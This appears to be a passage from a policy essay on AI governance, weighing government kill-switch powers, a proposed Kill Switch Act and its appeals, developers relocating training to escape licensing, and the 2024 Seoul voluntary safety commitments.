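A government that can stop dangerous models can also stop models it dislikes, or threaten to do so to get something else it wants. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well.

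Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would need to identify an incident, keep the order proportionate and eventually defend it in court. The order would apply during the appeal, so a company could lose weeks of business before a judge ruled that the order should never have been issued.

The US government already has blunter tools, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. A law that stated the grounds for acting and allowed appeals might restrain officials more than they are now. Leaving these decisions to companies also concentrates power, since a few chief executives now make them.

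#### Relocation and competition between countries

If one country required permission to train, a developer could move its training elsewhere, though moving hundreds of thousands of chips and securing the power to run them would take a long time and be hard to hide. The EU's rules are harder to avoid this way because they apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

The larger difficulty is that governments can argue, like Anthropic, that pausing alone may leave them behind. *Certified Safe* itself accepts that regulation must not slow American developers so much that the US loses its lead in AI. An agreement between countries would remove that objection, but the hardware for verifying compliance is still mostly at the proposal stage.

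At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. These voluntary commitments are the closest thing to an international gate. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, and have since adopted rules that let them take their competitors' behaviour into account.
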